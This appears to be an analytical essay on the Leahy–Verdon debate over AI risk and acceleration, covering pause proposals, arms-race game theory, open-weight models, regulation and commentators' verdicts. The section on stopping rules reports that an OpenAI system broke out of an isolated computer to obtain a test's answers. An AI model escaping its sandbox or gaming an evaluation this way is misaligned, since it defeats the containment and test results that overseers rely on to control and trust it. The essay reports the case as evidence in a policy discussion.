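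This is a better answer than "not now", and engineers routinely use the method. It works if the correction arrives before the damage. Verdon said that the people at the top of a society get little information and act slowly, while an engineer testing code gets a result in seconds, so he would leave decisions to the engineers. But engineers use those results to correct what they are trying to improve, which may not be what endangers everybody else, and it would fall to the slower people at the top to halt a race between companies.

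Verdon also arguably helped Leahy's case by saying that sudden interventions cause chaotic reactions, as when a central bank changes interest rates drastically overnight. If he is right, mild controls introduced early should do less harm than an emergency ban introduced late, and waiting until the danger is obvious makes an emergency ban more likely.

Others in the session criticized the safety camp using one of its own stories, in which a machine told to make paperclips converts the whole world into them because nobody mentioned that people matter more. A speaker said that those who would stop AI to make it safe make the same mistake, by pursuing safety so single-mindedly that they forget what AI is for. The criticism applies to someone who would accept a permanent halt to avoid any risk, but less to Leahy, who defended delay because everybody might be at risk, although he never said what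 level of risk would be low enough to resume development.

### Stopping rules since the debate

The listener had said that if an AI trained to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft instead hacked the computer it was running on, people would need to slow down and work out why. The OpenAI system that Leahy cited in August 2026 came very close to this when it broke out of an isolated computer to get the answers to a test. By the listener's standard, the time to slow down has probably come.

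Progress has also been fast enough to strain any control loop that runs through a legislature. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks, mostly in software, by how long a skilled person would need to complete them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the length of tasks AI could complete half the time had risen from a few seconds in 2019 to about an hour, doubling roughly every seven months and possibly faster towards the end. Even at the seven-month rate, a government that takes two years to pass a law will face systems that can handle tasks about eleven times as long as when it began. Long tasks are not necessarily dangerous, but the listener's "plenty of time" looks much less safe than it did in 2024.

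In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development, and on 30 November he announced a delay at his own company (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that Anthropic had decided its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it then had, so it moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called a delay of at least six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

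Amodei's decision is some evidence that developers will stop when they see a reason to, and it refutes the claim that competition makes any pause impossible. But it paused only the pretraining of one model at one company, and only until January. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also making other sacrifices, such as moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to working on alignment and safety.

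Amodei also wants legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that his principles include outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a speed limit to keep AI from taking over the whole process of improving itself. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Leahy would presumably make the same complaint, since better security and more careful staff do not rule out a bad outcome if nobody knows how to align the machine.

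According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on the same day that AI laboratories agree on limits to how intelligent their systems may become, and have safeguards in place before each step up. The proposal sets a condition instead of the date Leahy asked about, so nobody has to predict when AI will become dangerous. But somebody has to be able to tell when a system has reached the next limit and whether the safeguards are good enough.

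A week earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested how to tell. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that he wanted laboratories to share a measure called perplexity, and Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) specified that the limits could rest partly on it. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

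perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece that actually came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20, as if choosing among twenty equally likely options, and raising that probability to one in two would lower the perplexity to 2. Under such a rule, a laboratory could not go below an agreed perplexity on an agreed set of texts until it had shown that its safeguards were adequate.

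Perplexity is an attractive measure because laboratories can calculate it exactly, and because better prediction has generally gone with greater ability. It is also an obvious candidate for Goodhart's law. Developers can train models by reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error on tasks. This can make a model a better agent without making it better at predicting text, so a company could build a more capable agent without crossing the perplexity limit. Leahy's coffee-fetching robot would worry him because of how well it pursues its goal, which perplexity does not measure.

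## How far to limit competition, and who should hold power

A limit on AI restrains only the laboratories and countries that accept it. Verdon raised this problem a little over an hour into the debate, in a discussion of war and global competition. The listener who took notes thought it was beside the point. The chapter lasts only three minutes, but much of what the two men argued about in the next hour and a half depends on this problem.

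### Whether rivals would stop

Verdon believes a country that slows down will be dominated by one that doesn't. Leahy thinks rivals can agree to hold back, as people have done with other dangers. Who is right depends partly on how dangerous each rival thinks the race is.

Suppose two states each choose whether to race towards advanced AI or to pause. A state scores 100 if it survives level with its rival, 110 if it survives with a lead, 60 if it survives but falls behind, and 0 if AI destroys everyone. Each state that races adds the same risk of destruction. The values are invented to show how the best choice changes with the risk. The table gives one state's average scores.

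| Risk added by each racer | Both pause | It races alone | Both race | It pauses alone | Its best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 100 | 104.5 | 90 | 57 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 10% | 100 | 99 | 80 | 54 | Do what the rival does |
| 30% | 100 | 77 | 40 | 42 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

At 5%, Verdon is right. Both states race and score 90, although both would score 100 if they paused together. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and good intentions do not solve it. At 30%, a selfish government would stop even if its rival carried on, which is why Leahy tries to convince governments that superintelligence would destroy whoever built it.

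At a 10% risk, neither state wants to race alone, but each will race if it suspects the other of racing. With these scores, a state should pause only if it is more than 96% sure that its rival has paused. So an agreement might work, but only with very good inspection. The two governments would also have to judge the danger similarly, because a state that puts the risk at 5% will race against one that puts it at 30%.

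### Fighter jets and the AI that could draw them

Leahy then asked whether the F-16's blueprints should be open source. In the listener's paraphrase, he demanded an answer several times, then said he was only probing Verdon's intuition and wasn't making a point. He immediately asked whether an AI that could design an F-16 should be open source. The listener recorded no clear answer to either question, although the Machine Learning Street Talk chapter lasts almost ten minutes.

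Leahy's questions were clearly leading to the argument that if the blueprints should stay secret, and a freely available AI would draw them for anyone who asked, then publishing the AI amounts to publishing the blueprints. The second question made it hard to believe that he had asked the first without a point in mind. Verdon was probably as wary of giving a simple answer here as he had been when Leahy asked about bans.

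Leahy had a good reason to ask, though. When he explained online why he asks such questions, he gave open-source AI as his example. He said more than one opponent had refused to agree that if AGI were dangerous, nobody should publish it, and he presumably wanted to know whether Verdon would refuse too. The commenter who defended Leahy against the listener thought Verdon seemed to see open source as purely good, but admitted that F-16s were not a great example.

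Blueprints are only a small part of what it takes to make a fighter jet, which weakens the example. The builder also needs specialist factories and an engine whose turbine blades can survive in gas hotter than their melting point. Most countries that can build a fighter could also design one. Verdon could therefore have said that publishing the blueprints would do little harm, which would have ended the argument about AI. A trained AI model is much closer to a finished product than a blueprint is. Anyone who downloads one needs only computers to run it, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

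Smallpox would have been a better example. Scientists published the virus's genome in the 1990s, when hardly anyone could have built a virus from it. In 2018 Canadian researchers described how they had made horsepox, a related virus, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. The published smallpox genome had been fairly harmless at first, but it became more dangerous as viruses became easier to make, and by then nobody could withdraw it. This example makes Leahy's second question stronger than his own example did. An AI clever enough to design a fighter jet might also help people make things from blueprints that are already public.

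A month after the debate, two investors had nearly the same argument. Confino (2024), in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*, reported that Vinod Khosla and Marc Andreessen had argued one weekend about whether the pursuit of AGI should be open source. Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, asked whether Andreessen would open source the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Andreessen asked in reply what OpenAI was doing to keep out Chinese spies. He argued that if AI really was like the bomb, an ordinary company's security was absurdly weak.

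The history of the atomic bomb gives each of them some support. Soviet spies stole the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy. But the Soviet Union still had to produce the plutonium, which took years. The American government also published a general account of the physics in August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima, but left out the engineering details.

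Leahy's position is closer to that compromise than to a general dislike of openness. According to Clearer Thinking, he moved from open models at EleutherAI to closed work at Conjecture because AI's abilities were growing much faster than people's ability to control them.

### When openness helps the defender

The two men spent the next eight minutes discussing the offence–defence balance, which compares the cost of an attack with the cost of preventing it or repairing the damage. If a one-dollar attack takes ten dollars to stop, the balance strongly favours the attacker.

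Verdon's plan to share AI widely relies on the balance between attack and defence. Suppose 100 people own equally good machines and one of them attacks. The other 99 can stop the attack if doing so takes less than 99 times the resources the attacker used. But this works only if they pool their resources. If each of them guards only their own house, the attacker can choose one house and fight on equal terms. People usually pool their defences by paying for police and armies, so even a society with widely shared AI would need some of the central power that Verdon distrusts.

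Computer security shows why equal access does not always favour defenders. Suppose a program has 20 hidden flaws and an attacker needs to find only one that the defender has missed. AI gives both sides the same chance, x, of finding any particular flaw, and the defender repairs whatever it finds straight away. If the searches are independent, the chance that the attacker gets in is:

P = 1 − (1 − x(1 − x))^20

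Here x(1 − x) is the chance that the attacker finds a particular flaw and the defender does not.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | Over 99% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

Giving both sides better tools helps the attacker at first, because only the attacker has found many of the flaws. Later it helps the defender, who finds nearly all of them. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described this pattern in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). Verdon could therefore be right about the eventual outcome of open AI, even if Leahy is right that the transition is dangerous.

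Real defenders are also slower than the one in this calculation. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows that the US National Security Agency had been secretly exploiting. In April a group called the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting it. In May attackers used the tool in WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in English hospitals. Many organizations had not installed the fix in the two months since its release. Verdon could point out that a powerful agency had kept the flaw secret for years, and Leahy could point out that the worst damage came after the Shadow Brokers published the tool.

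The delay is longer in medicine. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, then needed eleven months to test it and get it approved in the United States. AI may cut vaccine design to hours but shorten the trials far less. Open release helps defenders only where defence takes no more resources than attack and arrives in time, and both conditions vary by field.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed a position between the two camps called d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralization, democracy or differential. He wants to speed up technologies that make defence easier, so that society depends less on a central authority for safety. This would disperse power, as Verdon wants, while inventions arrive in a safer order, as Leahy wants. Better air filters and vaccines fit the plan well, but AI fits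 it less well because people can exploit the flaws a model finds as well as repair them.

### Who would enforce the limits

Verdon's main complaints are that companies capture their regulators and that regulators are too rigid to learn. Capture happens because a regulated company has more reason than anyone else to study and influence its regulator. Even honest rules can favour large firms. If complying with a rule costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $20 million.

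This is a reason to write rules carefully, but it doesn't show that fewer rules are always better. Makers of leaded gasoline used their influence to avoid a ban, so industry pressure produced too little regulation. The limit on computing power that Leahy's colleagues proposed would also restrict the largest laboratories first, although it would reach smaller ones as computing became cheaper.

Nuclear power is a better example for Verdon. Coal kills hundreds of times as many people per unit of electricity, mostly through air pollution, yet American companies have started very few reactors since the 1970s, partly because regulation made them slow and expensive to build. People blame an official for approving a reactor that fails, but not for the deaths from coal smoke that another reactor would have prevented. An AI regulator might similarly block medicines or safety research without anyone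 noticing the loss.

Leahy said he didn't trust existing institutions or leaders to handle extremely powerful technology, though he thought people might build better ones, according to a machine transcript that a commenter quoted. Verdon had a similar distrust, but he wanted to spread power among many people, while Leahy wanted to delay the technology.

Spreading power, as Verdon wants, would also give it to people who are less careful than the officials he distrusts. Leahy wants to make everyone wait, which would require strong enforcement by institutions he doesn't trust. He wants to improve those institutions, but he would have to do that before dangerous AI arrives or rely on them as they are.

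Verdon spoke at length about freedom of choice. In the listener's summary, he argued that people should be free to build things or to live in the woods as Luddites. Leahy replied with an old joke comparing libertarians to house cats, which depend completely on a system they neither understand nor appreciate. The listener thought Leahy was playing to his own side. The commenter accepted that it was a quip but thought the point was valid.

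The joke is a little unfair to Verdon, because he wants whoever deploys an AI to be liable for the harm it does, and liability requires courts. But courts mostly act after the harm, and they cannot collect more money than a company has. Liability would therefore encourage companies to prevent ordinary accidents. It would do much less to prevent disasters large enough to bankrupt the company or kill the people who might have sued it, and moving to the woods would not protect anyone from those disasters either.

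Leahy generally thought that competition is useful within limits that somebody enforces. Companies compete by offering better or cheaper products partly because the law prevents them from burning down each other's factories. A reader of Mowshowitz's commentary on the debate was harsher, saying that the usual word for whatever is most inclined to grow is "cancer". A body survives by restraining competition among its cells, and a tumour escapes that restraint and often kills the body it depends on. Verdon could answer that the immune system provides much of this restraint without central control, and can itself cause illness when it attacks too readily.

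A reader of *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* thought the main disagreement between the camps was whether markets have "inherently aligning behavior". Markets give sellers a reason to serve the people who pay them, but much less reason to protect anyone else, as with leaded gasoline. A company might therefore happily keep paying for an AI that manipulates its rivals' customers or breaks into their computers. Markets would align AI with humanity only if somebody made such behaviour unprofitable, and Verdon's liability rule would do so only when the victims could identify who had harmed them.

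### The remark about force

Leahy used an example involving lethal force to illustrate his argument that society must limit competition. A commenter on the listener's notes called it the "headshot comment" and described it as a thought experiment that someone could take for a veiled death threat against Verdon. According to Mowshowitz, Verdon called the remark a mistake but did not seem worried by it.

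Mowshowitz reports that Verdon afterwards claimed on Twitter that Leahy had called for violence, and continued to label his opponents as future terrorists. Mowshowitz compared the claim with the transcript and rejected it completely. He took Leahy to be describing the social contract, under which people give up violence against one another and the state keeps a monopoly on force. On this view, people can argue with words because armed officials stop them from settling arguments by force. Mowshowitz found no threat in the remark and no call for others to attack anyone. He thought Verdon's accusation was either deliberate nonsense or a sign of serious paranoia.

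Even so, Mowshowitz called the illustration a tactical error, because Leahy didn't need it and it gave Verdon a chance to misrepresent him. The commenter agreed with nearly everything else Leahy said in the debate but was embarrassed by the illustration. The commenter considered it rude, even after making some allowance for a frustrating three-hour argument, but did not think Leahy meant it as a threat.

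Mowshowitz is a firm critic of Verdon, but his interpretation fits what Leahy was arguing at the time. Verdon's calm response is also evidence against his later accusation. Verdon may have become more uneasy on reflection, since Forbes had revealed his identity only two months earlier. That would explain some anger at Leahy's choice of example, but Leahy was still arguing for law rather than calling for murder.

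The accusation also distracted from a reasonable question Verdon could have asked about how a worldwide ban on AI would be enforced. Like all laws, such a ban would ultimately depend on force. In March 2023 Yudkowsky had written in Time that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Leahy's distinction between private violence and lawful force works well inside a country, where courts and voters can hold the police to account, but less well between countries, because no world government exists to decide when force is lawful.

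### Open models and state control

The balance Verdon hoped for, with open models close behind the best private ones, has partly come about. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model, which means it published the model's trained numbers so that anyone with suitable computers can run it. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's closed model o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. OpenAI had released the first preview of o1 four months earlier.

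A gap that small makes a monopoly on advanced AI look less likely than Verdon feared in 2023. However, it leaves out models that laboratories use internally and have not released. Power also depends on how many copies of a model someone can run. A company with a thousand times as many chips as its rival can run a thousand times as many copies of the same free model. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes, roughly thirty times the memory of an ordinary laptop. Companies and universities can run a model that size, but few individuals can at home.

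For Leahy, the same gap limits how long defenders have to prepare. If open models stay about four months behind, then defenders have only four months from when a closed model can find dangerous flaws in software until anyone can download a model that does the same, with no company monitoring its use. That is longer than the two months hospitals had to protect themselves from WannaCry, but they needed to install only one patch.

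The American government has had more success in controlling chips than models. In April 2025 it required Nvidia to get a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to satisfy earlier export rules. In July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences. Officials had closed a large market and agreed to reopen it within about three months, which gives some support to Verdon's worry about how much power would come from controlling Nvidia.

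Models are harder to control. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted open ones. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. Officials can order a company to withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall an open one from everyone who has downloaded it. The rule would therefore have restrained American laboratories with closed models while hardly affecting Chinese open models that were nearly as capable.

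In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz relays Senator Mark Warner's account of a meeting with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, at which they discussed open models and testing AI for national security before release. Warner agreed that America needed to win the AI race but rejected doing so with "no guardrails at all". Mowshowitz attributes Huang's support for open models partly to Nvidia's commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains when more people run their own AI.

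The same newsletter reports that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. A day earlier, Secretary of State Marco Rubio was reportedly telling diplomats to play down talk of an American "tech kill switch". A government's ability to shut down dangerous AI may reassure people who share Leahy's fears, but it also gives other countries a reason to prefer models that Washington cannot switch off, and nobody could stop those models in an emergency.

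The United States and China have begun to discuss limits. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, three months after the debate, to talk about the risks of AI. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The agreement suggests that rivals will at least consider restraint, and keeping decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands could prevent a catastrophic mistake. But it covers only nuclear weapons, so both countries can honour it while racing to make their AI more powerful. It also includes no inspections that could make either government 96% sure of what the other is doing.

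## What commentators and the participants concluded

Few detailed verdicts on the debate exist, and nearly all appeared on one online forum popular with rationalists, where many readers share Leahy's fear of AI. Verdon has many fans, but no prominent e/acc supporter appears to have published a full assessment. The hosts don't seem to have named a winner.

### Mowshowitz and the three Verdons

Mowshowitz wrote the longest assessment. Two months earlier, he had written in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* that Verdon's plan for the future would provide nothing Mowshowitz valued. He believed that Verdon put growth, technology and capitalism ahead of nearly everything else, including avoiding the risk of human extinction. He did not blame the whole movement for this, since according to surveys he cited, perhaps 15% of the people who used the e/acc label went that far.

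He was more generous about the debate, which he thought was a good, fair discussion. He thought Verdon had asked Leahy excellent questions, many of which have no good answer. He also found that he, Verdon and Leahy had remarkably similar ideas of how the world works, though their few differences were enough to change the most important decisions. Leahy also noticed the similarity during the debate.

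Mowshowitz was bothered that Verdon did not seem to be the same person throughout, and described three versions of him. The reasonable Verdon "talks price", meaning he accepts that there are downsides on both sides and argues about how large they are. Mowshowitz thought he could happily work with him. A looser Verdon made bolder claims, got carried away with physics metaphors and passed himself off as the reasonable one. Mowshowitz would still have welcomed him to a civil discussion, and wished that he were the one leading e/acc. The third Verdon was the combative one on Twitter, where Mowshowitz accused him of lying and trolling. This version did not appear in the debate, which Mowshowitz thought made it less dramatic but more fruitful.

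Critics of Verdon's looser statements accuse him of motte and bailey, which means defending a modest claim when challenged and returning to a bolder one afterwards. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named the tactic in 2005 after a type of medieval castle, whose occupants lived in a pleasant courtyard, the bailey, and retreated to a fortified mound, the motte, when attacked. Verdon and Leahy both called it "bait and switch".

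Growth is the clearest example. Verdon admitted that growth was not his only terminal value, but Mowshowitz complained in a footnote that he could not tell whether Verdon "worships the God of Civilization", because this was one of the points on which Verdon kept switching. Verdon and Leahy can discuss which technologies are worth the risk if growth is one value among several, but not if growth is what "good" means. If Verdon takes the first view whenever an opponent objects and the second the rest of the time, the opponent never gets to argue against the view Verdon will act on.

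Mowshowitz also noticed that Verdon tended to say he was asking only for something mild, within minutes of asking for much more. Verdon did the same in his 2026 interview with Manifold, when he said that he had only been arguing for maintaining variety and continuing to explore, which almost anyone could support. Far fewer people would accept his claims earlier in the conversation that people must accelerate or die out and that nobody has the power to stop progress.

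Still, the charge is easy to make against anybody who talks for three hours without a script. People can sincerely hold both a modest view and a bold one, and they cheat only if they present evidence for the modest view as support for the bold one. Mowshowitz may also have looked harder for inconsistency in Verdon than in Leahy. He described Leahy as consistent, straightforward and relatively extreme, and gave him only one persona.

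The debate seems to have changed Mowshowitz's view of Verdon a little, since the admission about growth contradicted what Mowshowitz had written in December. It did not improve his opinion of the movement. After seeing Verdon's subsequent Twitter posts, he wrote that he was glad to have analysed one such debate and saw no need to ever do it again.

### The listener and Leahy's defender

The listener who took notes on the friendship exchange held a position between the two camps, though in practice closer to e/acc. The listener thought that AI might one day threaten humanity but was nowhere near doing so, and that safety research was therefore valuable but not urgent. The listener had hoped to hear solid, preferably new, arguments against developing AI at full speed.

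Leahy was therefore the one with something to prove, and the listener was harder on him. To the listener, Verdon seemed to have come in good faith but without a plan, and Leahy to want an easy win and to convince the audience that Verdon was an evil hypocrite. The listener called the debate tribal posturing by two men who talked past each other, and thought Leahy's conduct embarrassed the AI safety movement.

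The main complaint was that Leahy gave no direct argument about the danger of AI until two hours and forty minutes into the debate. MLST's published chapter times broadly support this. The two chapters named after AI and existential risks make up about 9% of the time between the start of the debate and the closing reflections, and the longer one comes near the end. Leahy did raise AI elsewhere. According to a machine transcript, he compared it to genetically engineering "super tigers", which he thought people would at least want to discuss first, but Verdon began speaking before he could finish the point.

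One commenter, who shared Leahy's fears and already knew his arguments, watched the same three hours and thought Leahy was right about everything, while Verdon made a few interesting points but was mostly incoherent or evasive. In the commenter's view, Leahy spent hours looking for a crux, a point of disagreement on which changing one's mind would change one's overall conclusion, and Verdon would not let him reach one. The commenter asked what else Leahy could have done.

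In the listener's version of the debate, Verdon would say why he wanted to accelerate, and Leahy would say that if people build AI before solving certain problems, everyone will die. Verdon would then give his reasons for thinking the risk was low, and Leahy would answer them one at a time until they knew exactly where they disagreed. They could also have agreed at the beginning that they both wanted life to flourish. They more or less agreed on this near the end, when the debate had lost its energy.

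The listener also repeated the objection that Leahy, in using the dice and the urn, had assumed what he needed to prove about AI. The listener suspected that the commenter had missed this gap because they already agreed with Leahy's conclusion, and said that Leahy was preaching to the choir.

This criticism of Leahy's performance is fair, but his questions were better than it suggests. The question of whether someone would ban a sufficiently dangerous technology assumes nothing about AI, and Leahy had a sensible reason for asking it first. But the answer is useful only if the discussion then moves on to the danger, and Leahy left almost no time for that. Verdon's slow replies were partly to blame, and the listener agreed that Verdon had resisted even harmless questions. But Leahy could see within twenty minutes that his method was not working, and he kept using it for another two hours.

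Sceptics would have most wanted to hear why Leahy thinks a capable machine would get out of control, which was missing from the debate. MLST's *Munk Debate on AI Commentary* summarizes a conversation between Tim Scarfe, one of the programme's presenters, and David Foster about another debate on whether AI threatens human existence. Scarfe and Foster found the panellists' arguments largely speculative and were particularly unimpressed by the physicist Max Tegmark, who had warned of extinction without giving a credible account of how it would happen. Leahy might not have satisfied them either, because he dislikes describing exactly how AI would kill people, but he could at least have given his reasons for expecting a loss of control.

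### What a moderator could have done

Leahy's defender thought the moderator should have intervened. Mowshowitz, who otherwise mostly agreed with the defender, praised the moderator for staying out of the debate almost entirely and for intervening well when he did. They were probably judging him by different standards, since a moderator who stays silent favours neither speaker but also lets either of them use up the audience's time.

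*Debate experiments at The Curve, LessOnline and Manifest*, an organizer's account of several such events, supports the defender. The organizer had come to think that the moderator matters a great deal, and that the best moderators force speakers to engage with difficult questions. The organizer's example was Dwarkesh Patel, who knows a lot about AI and presses his guests for specifics. Verdon had turned down Patel's offer to debate. The organizer called this view of moderators a "current top theory", and it rests on a handful of events, but it fits this debate well. A moderator could have saved most of the first hour by insisting on a yes or no about bans after two minutes and then asking Leahy to make his case about AI.

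Opening statements would have achieved much the same without a forceful moderator. There was no time for them, since MLST's chapter times show the discussion of bans starting about a minute and a half into the debate. In Leahy's earlier debate with George Hotz, each man's opening statement took ten minutes. At the Munk Debate on AI, held by a Canadian foundation in June 2023, each of the four speakers had six minutes, as von Wendt (2023) explains in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?* Six minutes would have been enough for Leahy to give the argument that the listener waited more than two and a half hours to hear.

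### Leahy as a spokesman

Another commenter thought that Verdon had won even though his arguments were bad. The commenter said that most viewers notice who seems at ease rather than check arguments, and that Leahy had failed to make them see that Verdon was being evasive. The commenter called Verdon a world-class propagandist and suspected that he had accepted the debate only because he expected to win.

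This commenter worried most about technically skilled people who were close to joining Verdon's following, and wanted Leahy to stop debating until someone better qualified could replace him. The commenter proposed Yoshua Bengio, as an experienced professor who could set the terms of a serious discussion. Another reader replied that Verdon was not worth Bengio's time. When Leahy's defender asked for evidence that Leahy had come off so badly, the commenter offered none. The defender also pointed out that praise from Verdon's fans under the video would be weak evidence of what neutral viewers thought.

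Some readers of Mowshowitz's assessment had similar worries about Leahy's public manner. One disliked what he had become online and doubted that it would help. This reader recalled that fairly minor personality faults in the young Yudkowsky had led about a dozen people to spend far too much time hating him, whereas hardly anyone bothers to mock Nick Bostrom. Another cited the film *Don't Look Up*, in which a scientist loses her temper on television while warning of a comet, and concluded that only calm, polished people should speak about such dangers. A third reasonably objected that a film is not evidence of how the public behaves.

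Leahy's style hasn't noticeably softened since the debate. In 2026 the Modern CTO Podcast opened an episode with a clip of him that had been circulating online. In it he says that he is thirty and that none of his friends has children, and asks how badly one would have to abuse a mammal to produce that result. A more careful speaker would probably have avoided the remark, but it is probably why people shared the clip. That kind of attention is useful to a campaigner who wants politicians to know that voters are worried. None of these readers could tell whether it also wins over engineers who are wondering about e/acc.

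### What the two men made of it

Both men said afterwards that it had been a good discussion. They stayed to be interviewed, and the recording that Machine Learning Street Talk released in April 2024 ends with more than twenty minutes of these interviews.

Verdon soon became less friendly, complaining on Twitter that Leahy had been grandstanding and inviting Yudkowsky to debate him next. Mowshowitz took this complaint more seriously than the accusation that Leahy had called for violence. He admitted that some of Leahy's questions sounded like attempts to trap Verdon, but thought they had a clear purpose. He also thought it was right to spend most of the first two hours examining Verdon's views, because most people already knew Leahy's.

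That last point is doubtful. Mowshowitz knew Leahy's views well, but listeners had come to hear them and mostly didn't. Verdon had some reason to feel that only his own views were being examined. Still, "grandstanding" is the wrong word for most of what Leahy did, though it better suits his joke about libertarians and house cats. Someone performing for the crowd does not usually spend twenty minutes trying to get an answer from his opponent.

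The change in Verdon's tone can be explained simply, without three personas. As a commenter on the Munk Debate observed, it is harder to mock people to their faces than to mock their Twitter profiles. Still, Verdon can use both tones in the same conversation. When Steve Hsu asked him on Manifold what he says at parties to people who fear AI, he joked that he asks whether they have an anxiety disorder. Minutes later, he said that he wanted real discussions with such people, hoped they would challenge him too, and was happy to debate anyone one-on-one.

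Leahy, for his part, blamed Verdon's slow answers for using up the time.

### Whether anyone changed their mind

Nobody appears to have polled the audience before and after the debate, so there is no measure of whom it persuaded. The organizers of the Munk Debate did try to measure this, but their difficulties show that even a vote can prove little. Bengio and Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with Bengio and Tegmark, and 92% said they were prepared to change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organizers asked the audience to vote again by email. They first reported that agreement had fallen to 61%, then corrected the figure to 64%.

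LeCun and Mitchell officially won, but such a small shift could have happened without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 1,000 people voted at the start, 670 for the motion and 330 against. If 40% of the first group and 46% of the second answered the email, and everyone voted as before, the result would be 268 to 152, or 64% in favour. Von Wendt did not know how many people had answered. Many people may also have changed their minds in each direction and nearly cancelled one another out.

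Von Wendt, who admitted that he was heavily biased, had expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily. He thought their arguments were far stronger, although LeCun and Mitchell came across as quite convincing. One reader told him that his summary was as surprising to him as the vote had been to von Wendt. The reader thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points, but he had moved towards Bengio's view because Bengio raised a few points he had not considered, while the other side only repeated what he already believed.

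That reader's case shows why verdicts on a debate shouldn't be treated as evidence of persuasion, since someone can think a speaker lost and still learn something from him. The surviving verdicts on Verdon and Leahy mostly follow what the commentators already believed, as von Wendt's did. Leahy's defender said that Verdon had utterly failed to move anyone like the defender. The listener's opinion of AI risk did not change either, though the listener became more sceptical of people who treat Leahy as an authority.

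Some readers concluded that such debates are not worth having. One thought that people learn more from reading what each side has written, and that staging a fight makes the public conversation more hostile. The commenter on the Munk Debate disagreed, and thought that who won was a distraction and that a public debate is useful because it shows ordinary people that the danger of AI is a respectable subject to debate. If that is right, the viewers who mattered most were those who had never thought about the subject, and they are also the least likely to have recorded their reactions.
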